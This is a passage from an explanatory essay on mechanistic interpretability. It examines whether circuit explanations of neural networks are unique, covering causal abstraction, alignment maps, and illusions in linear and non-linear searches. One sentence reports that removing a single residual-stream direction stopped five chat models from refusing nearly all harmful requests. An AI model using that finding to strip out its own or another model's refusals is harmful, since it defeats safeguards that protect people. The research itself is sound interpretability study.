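The circuit-first search runs each circuit with everything else removed, which is a lenient test if the network computes the same thing in two places. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025), a position paper that Méloux co-wrote, gives a minimal example. An input $X$ is 0 or 1, two internal nodes $A$ and $B$ both copy it, and the output is $A \lor B$. If we set just one of $A$ and $B$ to 0, the output still equals $X$. So $A$ alone, $B$ alone and the two together are all perfect circuits.

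Choosing the sparsest circuit does not settle this. $A$ alone and $B$ alone are equally sparse, and because the network is symmetric, no reasonable simplicity criterion distinguishes them. The rule also excludes the only complete description, which has both nodes. In the XOR networks too, Méloux and colleagues found many incompatible circuits that were both accurate and minimal. Training for sparsity does not help much either, because in *Characterizing Mechanistic Uniqueness*, methods that make a network sparser correlated only weakly with uniqueness.

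Further interventions do single out one circuit in the two-node example. If we set $A$ to 1 while the input is 0, the real network outputs 1, but the circuit with only $B$ predicts 0 because $A$ isn't part of it. Setting $B$ to 1 rules out the circuit with only $A$ in the same way, leaving only the circuit with both nodes. Adding tests like these can never increase the number of explanations that fit perfectly. In a large network, though, a redundant pathway may be active only in some contexts, and nobody knows in advance which interventions will expose it.

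The result also depends on what replaces the removed parts. Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, picked twelve neurons that affect how Qwen3-0.6B, a small language model, answers questions about capital cities. Setting them to zero reduced the model's margin for the right answer by 27%. Replacing them with their values from other questions about capitals had almost no effect, because those values hardly vary between questions. The model relies on these neurons being active, but there is no sign that they carry information about the particular city.

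Interchange accuracy is a stricter test, yet all 159 mappings passed it. It scores each explanation only on patches at the locations specified in that explanation, so two explanations with different locations can both score perfectly. A natural next step would be to require each explanation to also predict the effects of patches at the locations specified in the others. Méloux and colleagues suggest stronger causal constraints, or validation by several criteria at once.

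### Rivals in language models

The count includes explanations that differ in any part of their structure, and some of these differences may be trivial. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) extracted 75 circuits from five Pythia language models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. The models had to copy a token from earlier in the prompt, so after A B C D A B C they should predict D. The researchers varied only how common the tokens were in the training data, and extracted each circuit three times.

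The circuits had different connections, even when nothing changed between extractions. But connections found for tokens of one frequency generally helped with tokens of other frequencies too. In the four larger models, the connections shared by most of the frequency groups were enough for at least 99% of the circuits' performance. Bayat Makou and colleagues also ran the tests on small transformers they had trained to follow two different rules. The tests detected that difference, so they can detect distinct mechanisms in at least some cases.

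The extraction method seems to pick more or less arbitrarily from a set of equivalent circuits. This makes the 85 XOR circuits less alarming, but the gate interpretations remain a concern because the Pythia circuits specify only which components are connected, not what each one computes. The result also does not hold everywhere. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) varied seven analysis choices and found that the alternative circuits were not functionally interchangeable.

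Language models also have redundancy, which weakens the objection that rival explanations exist only in toy networks. Yavuz gave three models of 1 to 1.7 billion parameters questions that take two steps to answer. For example, one question about *The Lion King* has the intermediate answer Simba and the final answer Scar. For each question, he chose twelve neurons and patched in their values from a simpler question that asks only for the intermediate answer (in this example, who the film's main character is). In 28 of 32 cases, this made the model rank the intermediate answer above the correct one.

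He then tried all 4,096 subsets of each group. In 17 of the 28 cases, two subsets with no neurons in common could each flip the answer. This happened in 13 of the 15 cases where the model only weakly favored the right answer, but in 4 of the 13 where it strongly favored it. He chose the dividing line after seeing some of the results, so the pattern needs a proper test. The subsets also fall far short of being rival algorithms, though they show that "these neurons produce the answer" can be true of more than one set of neurons in the same network.

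### Networks that behave alike

Two networks can also have the same behaviour but compute it differently. An explanation of one may then not apply to the other, even if only one explanation fits each network.

He, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Same behavior, different mechanism*, trained 30 recurrent networks with six hidden units each to read an input one step at a time and report whether the number of 1s so far is odd. All 30 have perfect accuracy. The team measured the interchange accuracy of every set of hidden units. The smallest set to score above 90% had two units in ten networks, three in nineteen, and four in one.

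They did the same for attention heads on the name-prediction task. GPT-2 small needed three heads, and five other models with the same architecture needed two each. The original circuit has 26 heads because it has to do the whole task, while these heads only have to carry the answer at the final token. The five models differ only in their random seeds, but OpenAI trained GPT-2 small separately, so its extra head may not be due to the seed. The number of heads varies among the five only at a stricter threshold of 95%, where some need two and others three.

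A difference in size is weak evidence of a different algorithm. At the 95% threshold, one model went from two heads to three and back late in training, while its accuracy hardly changed. Its best pair of heads fell slightly below the threshold and then recovered, so the model probably did not switch algorithms twice.

These experiments also contain the best evidence that a search for the smallest set can have a unique answer. In each of the five models, exactly one of the 10,296 possible pairs of heads passes the 90% threshold. This establishes which heads carry the answer at the final token, but not what algorithm they implement. Showing uniqueness also takes more interventions than showing that some set of a given size is enough, which requires finding only one set that works. He and colleagues needed between 32 and about 45,000 interventions for each claim that a set was enough, in models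 of up to 7.6 billion parameters, and between 100,000 and 300,000 to test every pair of heads.

### When two networks share an interpretation

If different circuits can implement the same algorithm, we need a way other than comparing circuits to tell whether two networks run the same algorithm. In *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, Sun and Toneva (2026) call two interpretations equivalent if every network that implements one also implements the other. Nobody can list all those networks, so Sun and Toneva sample some by altering components outside a network's circuit, which should not change its algorithm.

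The test then measures whether a network's activations are closer to those of its own altered version or to those of the other network. Closeness means how accurately a linear map can turn one set of activations into the other. If the two networks share an interpretation, neither set should be consistently closer, and the score is near 1. If each network is always closer to its own altered version, the score is 0. The test doesn't require a description of the algorithm.

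To check the score, Sun and Toneva wrote six algorithms that decide whether a list of ten numbers contains each of 1 to 10 exactly once. Four sort the list and two look for duplicates by counting. For each algorithm, they generated 100 networks with different architectures and weights. Pairs of networks that implement the same algorithm scored high. The average score was 0.43 for pairs with different sorting algorithms and 0.01 for pairs with one sorting and one counting algorithm, so the score also reflects how similar two algorithms are.

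Earlier studies had found that the Pythia models use a different circuit from GPT-2 on the name-prediction task. The average scores were 0.73 and 0.92 within the two families and 0.13 between them. The low score between families agrees with those studies, but models in one family also share training data and design, which could make their activations similar whatever algorithm they use. Researchers also need a circuit before they can run the test, because it shows them which components are safe to alter. If several circuits fit, the result might depend on which one they start from.

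### Explanations as estimates

In a 2009 study, researchers put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner and showed it photographs of people. Because standard analyses did not correct for the number of comparisons, they found brain regions that seemed to respond to the people's emotions. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, named after this study, argues that interpretability has similar problems and should treat an explanation as a statistical estimate.

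Researchers would first state which questions about the network they want to answer, which explanations they will consider, and how they measure error. An explanation $e$ then has an average error of

$$L(e)=\sum_q w_q\,D\big(y_q,\,e(q)\big),$$

where $w_q$ is the weight given to question $q$ (the weights add up to 1), $y_q$ is the network's actual answer, $e(q)$ is the answer the explanation predicts, and $D$ measures the difference. The task is identifiable if only one explanation has the lowest error, apart from differences that the researchers have declared irrelevant. For example, they could declare in advance that swapping 0 and 1 in a neuron's gate does not count. Interchange accuracy is $1-L(e)$ when the questions are equally weighted patches and each prediction is simply right or wrong.

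On this definition, identifiability depends on the questions as well as the network. More data gives a better estimate of each explanation's error, but if two explanations are equally good, only new kinds of question can separate them. In that case, the paper recommends that researchers report the whole set of explanations that fit, not just the one their method returned.

It also recommends running the same analysis on randomised networks. In one demonstration, simple classifiers could predict the sentiment of film reviews from every layer of BERT far better than chance. But no layer did significantly better than 100 copies of BERT with random weights. This comparison detects explanations that don't depend on training, but it can't distinguish between two explanations that both fit the trained network better than a random one.

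### Does an explanation have to be unique?

Méloux and colleagues think a unique explanation may be unnecessary for predicting or controlling a network, but that the lack of one is a problem for anyone who wants to understand the network.

Control can work without a unique explanation. In five chat models, He and colleagues removed a single direction from the residual stream, and the share of harmful requests the models refused fell from between 65% and 91% to at most 1.4%. This result holds whether or not another direction would have worked equally well. In the two-node example, however, someone who accepts the circuit with only $A$ might try to stop the behaviour by disabling $A$, and would fail because $B$ does the same job. An explanation used for control must therefore be right about the effects of the planned interventions.

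Several valid theories of the same phenomenon coexist in other sciences, so perhaps we should not expect a network to have a single explanation. Classical mechanics, for example, has a Lagrangian and a Hamiltonian formulation. For a mass $m$ on a spring of stiffness $k$, the Lagrangian is $\tfrac12 m\dot x^2-\tfrac12 kx^2$, in terms of position and velocity, and the Hamiltonian is $p^2/2m+\tfrac12 kx^2$, in terms of position and momentum. Both lead to the same equation of motion, $m\ddot x=-kx$. Physicists use whichever is more convenient and don't regard having two formulations as a gap in their understanding of springs.

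The comparison with classical mechanics is reassuring only for some rival explanations. We can translate the Lagrangian into the Hamiltonian and back, and both predict the same result if we push the mass. Interchangeable circuits like those in Pythia may be related in much the same way. The two XOR algorithms are not, because they predict different results when an intermediate step changes.

This is a bigger problem for realists, who think that a network implements one particular algorithm and want to know which. *Dead Salmons* points out that a realist needs evidence that singles the algorithm out, though it does not reject realism. Ayonrinde and Jaburi would also weigh simplicity and other explanatory virtues. Doing so can rule out some contrived explanations, but it gives us no way to choose between $A$ and $B$. We shouldn't choose between them anyway, because "either pathway is enough"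 explains that network better than either circuit alone.

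## Causal abstraction as a defence, and the assumptions it needs

The theory of causal abstraction defines what it means for a network to run a particular algorithm, and DAS is a way of testing for this. Without such a definition, it is hard to settle whether a network runs the algorithm. The theory originated outside neural network research and covers the more general problem of when a simple causal model of something, such as an election, is faithful to a more detailed one.

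### Two routes to the same state

*Abstracting Causal Models* (Beckers and Halpern, 2018) gives the example of 99 people voting on a proposition. In the detailed model, each person's vote depends on which of two advertisements the campaign runs. The simple model divides the voters into three groups of 33 and records only how many people in each group vote in favour and which side wins. A map $\tau$ translates any state of the detailed model into a state of the simple one by adding up the votes in each group.

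Suppose we intervene on the detailed model by making 20 of the first 33 voters vote in favour and the other 13 against. We can run the detailed model with this change and then translate the result with $\tau$. Or we can translate the change first, so that it becomes "set the first group's total to 20", and then run the simple model. The simple model is an abstraction of the detailed one if both routes always lead to the same state:

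$$\tau(\mathrm{Run}(L_i))=\mathrm{Run}(H_{\omega(i)})$$

Here $L_i$ is the detailed model under intervention $i$, and $H_{\omega(i)}$ is the simple model under the translated intervention. Forcing just one voter to vote in favour has no translation, because it doesn't fix any group's total, so the definition doesn't cover it.

Beckers and Halpern show that an earlier definition was too permissive because it let researchers choose $\omega$ separately from $\tau$. In one of their examples, $X_1$ causes $X_2$ in the first model, while in the second model the two variables are unrelated. If the only permitted interventions on the second model set both variables to the same value, we can translate "set $X_1$ to 1" as "set both to 1", and each model then counts as a transformation of the other. Beckers and Halpern rule this out by deriving $\omega$ from $\tau$. They also require $\tau$ to reach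 every state of the simple model.

### Separate neurons and rotated subspaces

For a neural network, the detailed model consists of the activations and the simple model is the algorithm. In the most direct case, called constructive abstraction, each variable in the algorithm has its own group of neurons, and the groups do not overlap.

In *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025) build a small network for a task called hierarchical equality. The input is two pairs of items, and the answer is yes if both pairs match or if neither does. The obvious algorithm checks whether the first pair matches, whether the second pair matches, and whether those two results agree. In the network, two hidden units compare the first pair's items, $x_1$ and $x_2$, by computing $\max(0,x_1-x_2)$ and $\max(0,x_2-x_1)$. Both units are zero if the pair matches,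 and otherwise exactly one is positive. Setting both to zero therefore has the same effect as setting the algorithm's variable "the first pair matches" to true.

In trained networks, though, the same neurons usually help store several variables. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2023) extended the theory to cover this. In its example, a network should output 1 only if both of its inputs are 1. Its two hidden neurons hold the inputs in coordinates rotated by 20 degrees, and the output step undoes the rotation and checks whether the two numbers add up to 2.

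Suppose the input is (0, 1) and we patch in the first variable from (1, 1). The algorithm then predicts an output of 1. If we copy the first neuron's value, the sum is about 2.2 and the output is still 0. If we undo the rotation, copy the first coordinate and then rotate back, the sum is exactly 2 and the output is 1. The rotation is an alignment map, a one-to-one function that translates activations into the coordinates where we look for the variables.

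DAS normally searches for such a rotation. In earlier work, Geiger and others could not find the algorithm in any sets of neurons in a network trained on hierarchical equality, but they did find it after a rotation.

### The case for the theory

The theory's main attraction, as that failed search illustrates, is that it turns an explanation into a prediction that can be wrong. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues point out that researchers can measure and change every activation in a network exactly, so they can hold claims about its structure to a much higher standard than is possible in meteorology or economics, where researchers have to test their abstractions on systems they can barely control.

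Under this theory, some rival explanations can also be compatible. For example, a coarser algorithm for hierarchical equality computes whether the first pair matches and does everything else in one step. Both this algorithm and the more detailed one can be true of the same network. So some of the many explanations that Méloux and colleagues counted may be descriptions at different levels of detail. The two XOR formulas can't be reconciled this way, since neither is a coarser version of the other.

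The full definition of causal abstraction is much stricter than interchange accuracy. Its strong form requires every intervention on the algorithm to have a counterpart in the network, even one that gives the variables a combination of values that no input produces. Interchange accuracy tests only a sample of the values that occur on real inputs, and it checks only the output. For large language models, *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) describes the practical aim as approximate abstraction, with relaxed criteria. A defender of causal abstraction can therefore attribute an interpretability illusion to a lenient test instead of the theory.

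### Any algorithm fits any network

However, the definition puts no limit on how complicated the alignment map can be. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that without such a limit, every algorithm for a task aligns perfectly with every network that solves the task, given these assumptions:

- The possible inputs can be listed one by one, even if the list never ends. This is true of text and digital images.
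- No two inputs produce the same activations in any layer, so no layer loses information about the input.
- In every layer, some setting of the activations leads to each possible answer.
- The network is large enough to give each step of the algorithm its own neuron, in the right order, with a neuron to spare in each layer.
- The network solves the task.

None of these assumptions is far-fetched. Sutter, Minder and colleagues prove that the second almost always holds for transformers with random weights, if we ignore rounding. The third can fail in theory, but seems to hold for real language models.

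The proof builds an alignment map that works like a huge lookup table. In a small XOR example, a layer has two coordinates, one for the algorithm's variable and one spare. The four inputs produce four different activation vectors, and the map labels them (1, 1), (2, 2), (3, 3) and (4, 4), so that each coordinate alone identifies the input. Patching the variable replaces the first coordinate with its value from another input, which gives a mixed pair such as (2, 3). None of the 12 mixed pairs occurs naturally, so we can choose which activation vector each one maps back to. Since the pair identifies both inputs, we can work out what the algorithm should output and choose a vector that makes the later layers output it.

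When we patch from (0, 1) into (1, 0), the XOR formula with the variable "a or b" predicts 1, and the one with "a and not b" predicts 0. For each formula, we choose a vector that leads to the output it predicts. This gives us a map for each formula, and under these maps the same network implements both formulas perfectly. The later layers only have to turn the chosen vector into an answer, because we already worked out what the answer should be when we built the map.

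The same construction works for an infinite list of inputs. A single real number can hold a different label for each input, and more than enough activation vectors lead to each answer.

The theorem covers only interventions that use values from real inputs, as interchange accuracy does. It does not show that the strong form of the definition is trivial. But researchers normally test the weaker form.

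### Aligning algorithms with untrained networks

An alignment map might exist without anyone being able to find it, so Sutter, Minder and colleagues also trained maps by gradient descent. They compared rotations with non-linear maps, which were small invertible neural networks.

For hierarchical equality, they used an MLP with three layers of 16 units. With rotations, interchange accuracy for the obvious algorithm fell substantially in the third layer, which would suggest where the network stores the two variables. With non-linear maps, accuracy was close to perfect in every layer, so it no longer indicated where the variables were stored. On an MLP with random weights, the most complex map scored over 80% in the best of five runs, compared with about 50% for guessing.

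For the name-prediction task, they used Pythia models with 31 million to 410 million parameters and an algorithm with one variable, the order in which the names appear. Non-linear maps reached 100% accuracy on randomly initialised models of every size. The 410-million-parameter model started to learn the task only after about 3,000 training steps, but the largest non-linear map had nearly perfect accuracy throughout training. The accuracy of rotations roughly followed the model's own and came close to perfect only in the fully trained model.

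This last result supports the usual practice of using rotations. But rotations sometimes scored higher than the model itself, so they too may have learned part of the task.

The experiments on networks with random weights show that training a flexible map can produce the behaviour of an algorithm in a network that has not learned the task. This is arguably worse for the method than the theorem, which does not cover these networks because its last assumption is that the network solves the task.

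Training does not always find a map that fits an algorithm. A third algorithm for hierarchical equality copies the first item and then computes the answer in one step. Its score stayed near 50% with every kind of map, even though further experiments suggest that the activations contain the first item's identity. Sutter, Minder and colleagues suspect that their non-linear map was too small.

The name-prediction maps worked on new sentences but failed when those sentences contained names that were not in the training set. Perhaps the maps had learned which activations make the model output each name, much like the lookup table in the proof.

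### Accepting the conclusion

Geiger, Harding and Icard place the theorem in an older philosophical debate. Hilary Putnam and John Searle argued that if implementing a computation only requires some mapping from physical states to computational ones, then implementation is trivial. A common response was to require that the mapping also preserve causal relations. The theorem shows that this requirement doesn't prevent triviality if the mapping can be arbitrarily complicated.

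They accept this. They think the network does implement every algorithm in a minimal sense, because the map lets someone control the network in the algorithm's terms. But they deny that every true claim of this kind is a good explanation.

Geiger, Harding and Icard give the example of a circuit for hierarchical equality that computes whether the first pair matches, separately computes the final answer from all four items, and never checks the second pair on its own. A one-to-one translation still yields a variable for whether the second pair matches, which is true when the circuit's two results agree. But to set "the first pair matches" to false while leaving the second-pair variable alone, we have to change the first result and also rewire the answer unit so that it reports whether the second pair differs. Most people would not say that this circuit uses the obvious algorithm, and Geiger,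 Harding and Icard attribute that intuition to our standards for good explanations.

They think a good explanation should predict what the network does with inputs nobody has tried, or after further training. For example, a child who solves hierarchical equality with shapes and faces by using the obvious algorithm should also be able to solve it with arrows. They cite a study in which variables located with linear maps helped predict how a model would do on changed versions of a task, such as one with prices in a different currency.

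They also stress that the maps the theorem guarantees were hard to learn, and say that even multi-layered invertible networks could not learn them. This is true only of the algorithm that copies the first item, since the maps for the other algorithms were not hard to learn, including on networks with random weights.

The reply is persuasive, but it considerably weakens the claim that a network implements an algorithm. Readers will usually assume that the network does so in a way that other networks might not, and the minimal sense of "implements" no longer supports this. That support has to come from testing the map on new inputs, which is not part of the definition. The test does seem useful, since the non-linear name-prediction maps failed it.

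### Restricting the map

The simplest way to avoid the theorem is to allow only linear maps. The usual justification is the linear representation hypothesis, that networks store features in linear subspaces. Another argument is that later layers can easily read information stored this way.

If a network represents a variable non-linearly, a linear search will miss it, so a failed search is weak evidence that the network doesn't use the variable. Allowing non-linear maps can catch such cases, but then a successful search is weak evidence that the network does use it. Sutter, Minder and colleagues call this the non-linear representation dilemma and know of no principled way to decide how complex a map should be.

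The evidence on the hypothesis is mixed. Small recurrent networks trained to repeat sequences use a vector's direction to store a symbol's identity and the vector's length to store the symbol's position, so several positions share one line. Language models arrange the days of the week in a circle and numbers along a helix. A linear method can still handle a shape like the circle, because it lies in a two-dimensional subspace that a rotation can isolate and a patch can replace as a whole. In 2025, Geiger, Harding and Icard knew of no causal variable that a pretrained large language model stores non-linearly.

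Even if the hypothesis is true, linear maps can find variables that the network doesn't use. In *Parasite Features*, Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) started with a rule that English speakers don't follow, in which masculine subjects take singular verbs and feminine subjects take plural ones. They gave Pythia-1B sentence openings with singular subjects, such as "The man next to the counter" and "The woman next to the counter", so the model should always prefer "is". Yet with some linear maps, patching from the second opening into the first shifted the model strongly towards "are". Rotations had a weaker effect.

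The patching formula explains why the difference between rotations and other linear maps matters. Let $\Delta$ again be the difference between the two prompts' activations. If the map can be any invertible matrix, replacing one coordinate gives

$$h'=h+(w\cdot\Delta)\,u,\qquad w\cdot u=1.$$

The patch measures the difference $\Delta$ between the prompts along $w$ and moves the activation along $u$ by that amount. A rotation forces $w$ and $u$ to be the same vector of length one, but a general linear map does not. Let $n$ be a direction that separates the genders and $d$ a perpendicular direction that controls the verb, both of length one. With a linear map, we can choose $u=d$ and $w=kn+d$ for any number $k$. If the prompts do not differ along $d$, the patch then adds $k(n\cdot\Delta)$ along $d$, whereas a rotation that mixes $n$ and $d$ can add at most half of $n\cdot\Delta$. Suppose the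 genders differ by 2 along $n$ and changing the verb takes a movement of 5 along $d$. Such a rotation can move the activation by at most 1 along $d$, while a linear map with $k=2.5$ moves it by the required 5.

Sutter, Yao and colleagues prove that invertible linear maps like this exist whenever one direction separates the inputs cleanly enough and another controls the output. They also have a version for rotations, with stricter conditions. In the illusion that Makelov and colleagues described, later layers ignore the first direction, and the second is inactive on normal inputs. Neither condition is needed here, so removing the null-space part of a subspace may not reveal the problem.

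Nobody would propose the gender rule as an explanation of a real model, so finding it does little harm by itself. Their other main example, a carry variable in addition, is more worrying because a 2025 benchmark had treated it as plausible. When people add 27 and 64, they carry a one from the units to the tens. Meta's Llama 3.1 8B gets over 99% of such sums right, but searches using rotations had failed to find a carry variable in it. A search using a slightly more flexible linear map found one. Patching in its value from 18 + 11, which has no carry, should change the model's answer to 27 + 64 from 91 to 81, and patches like this worked well.

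But when Sutter, Yao and colleagues removed the two dimensions that the map used, the model's accuracy fell only from 99.1% to 98.8%. Removing random pairs of dimensions left it at 99.1% on average. This is strong evidence that Llama does not rely on those dimensions to add, though it isn't conclusive, because models can sometimes compensate for a missing part.

They also moved activations around the two-dimensional space that each map found and recorded the outputs. For both the gender rule and the carry, the two groups of prompts were separated along one diagonal, while the output changed along the other. For ordinary subject-verb agreement, each group of prompts already lay in the region that produces the matching verb. This comparison takes little effort and would be a sensible addition to any DAS result that uses more than a rotation.

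### Stating the assumptions

A claim based on causal abstraction therefore depends on assumptions about how the network stores information, and Lin and Liu (2026), in *Position*, argue that papers should disclose them. They checked ten mechanistic interpretability papers that used four kinds of method. None had a section on the assumptions under which its evidence would support its causal claims, and the papers often treated a good score on a measure such as faithfulness or alignment as enough support. Two people then coded a sample of 30 papers and found the same overall pattern, although some of the exact counts depended on the coding rules. A paper can state its assumptions without a separate section, but the frequent reliance on scores suggests that many do not.

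Lin and Liu want authors to say whether a claim is causal, how the evidence is supposed to establish it, and what it assumes. They also want authors to test at least one assumption and explain what would change if it failed. For a typical DAS result, the main assumptions would be that the variable lies in a linear subspace and that the map reveals the algorithm rather than supplying it. Researchers can test the second assumption, as they can for any subspace claim, by repeating the search with random weights.
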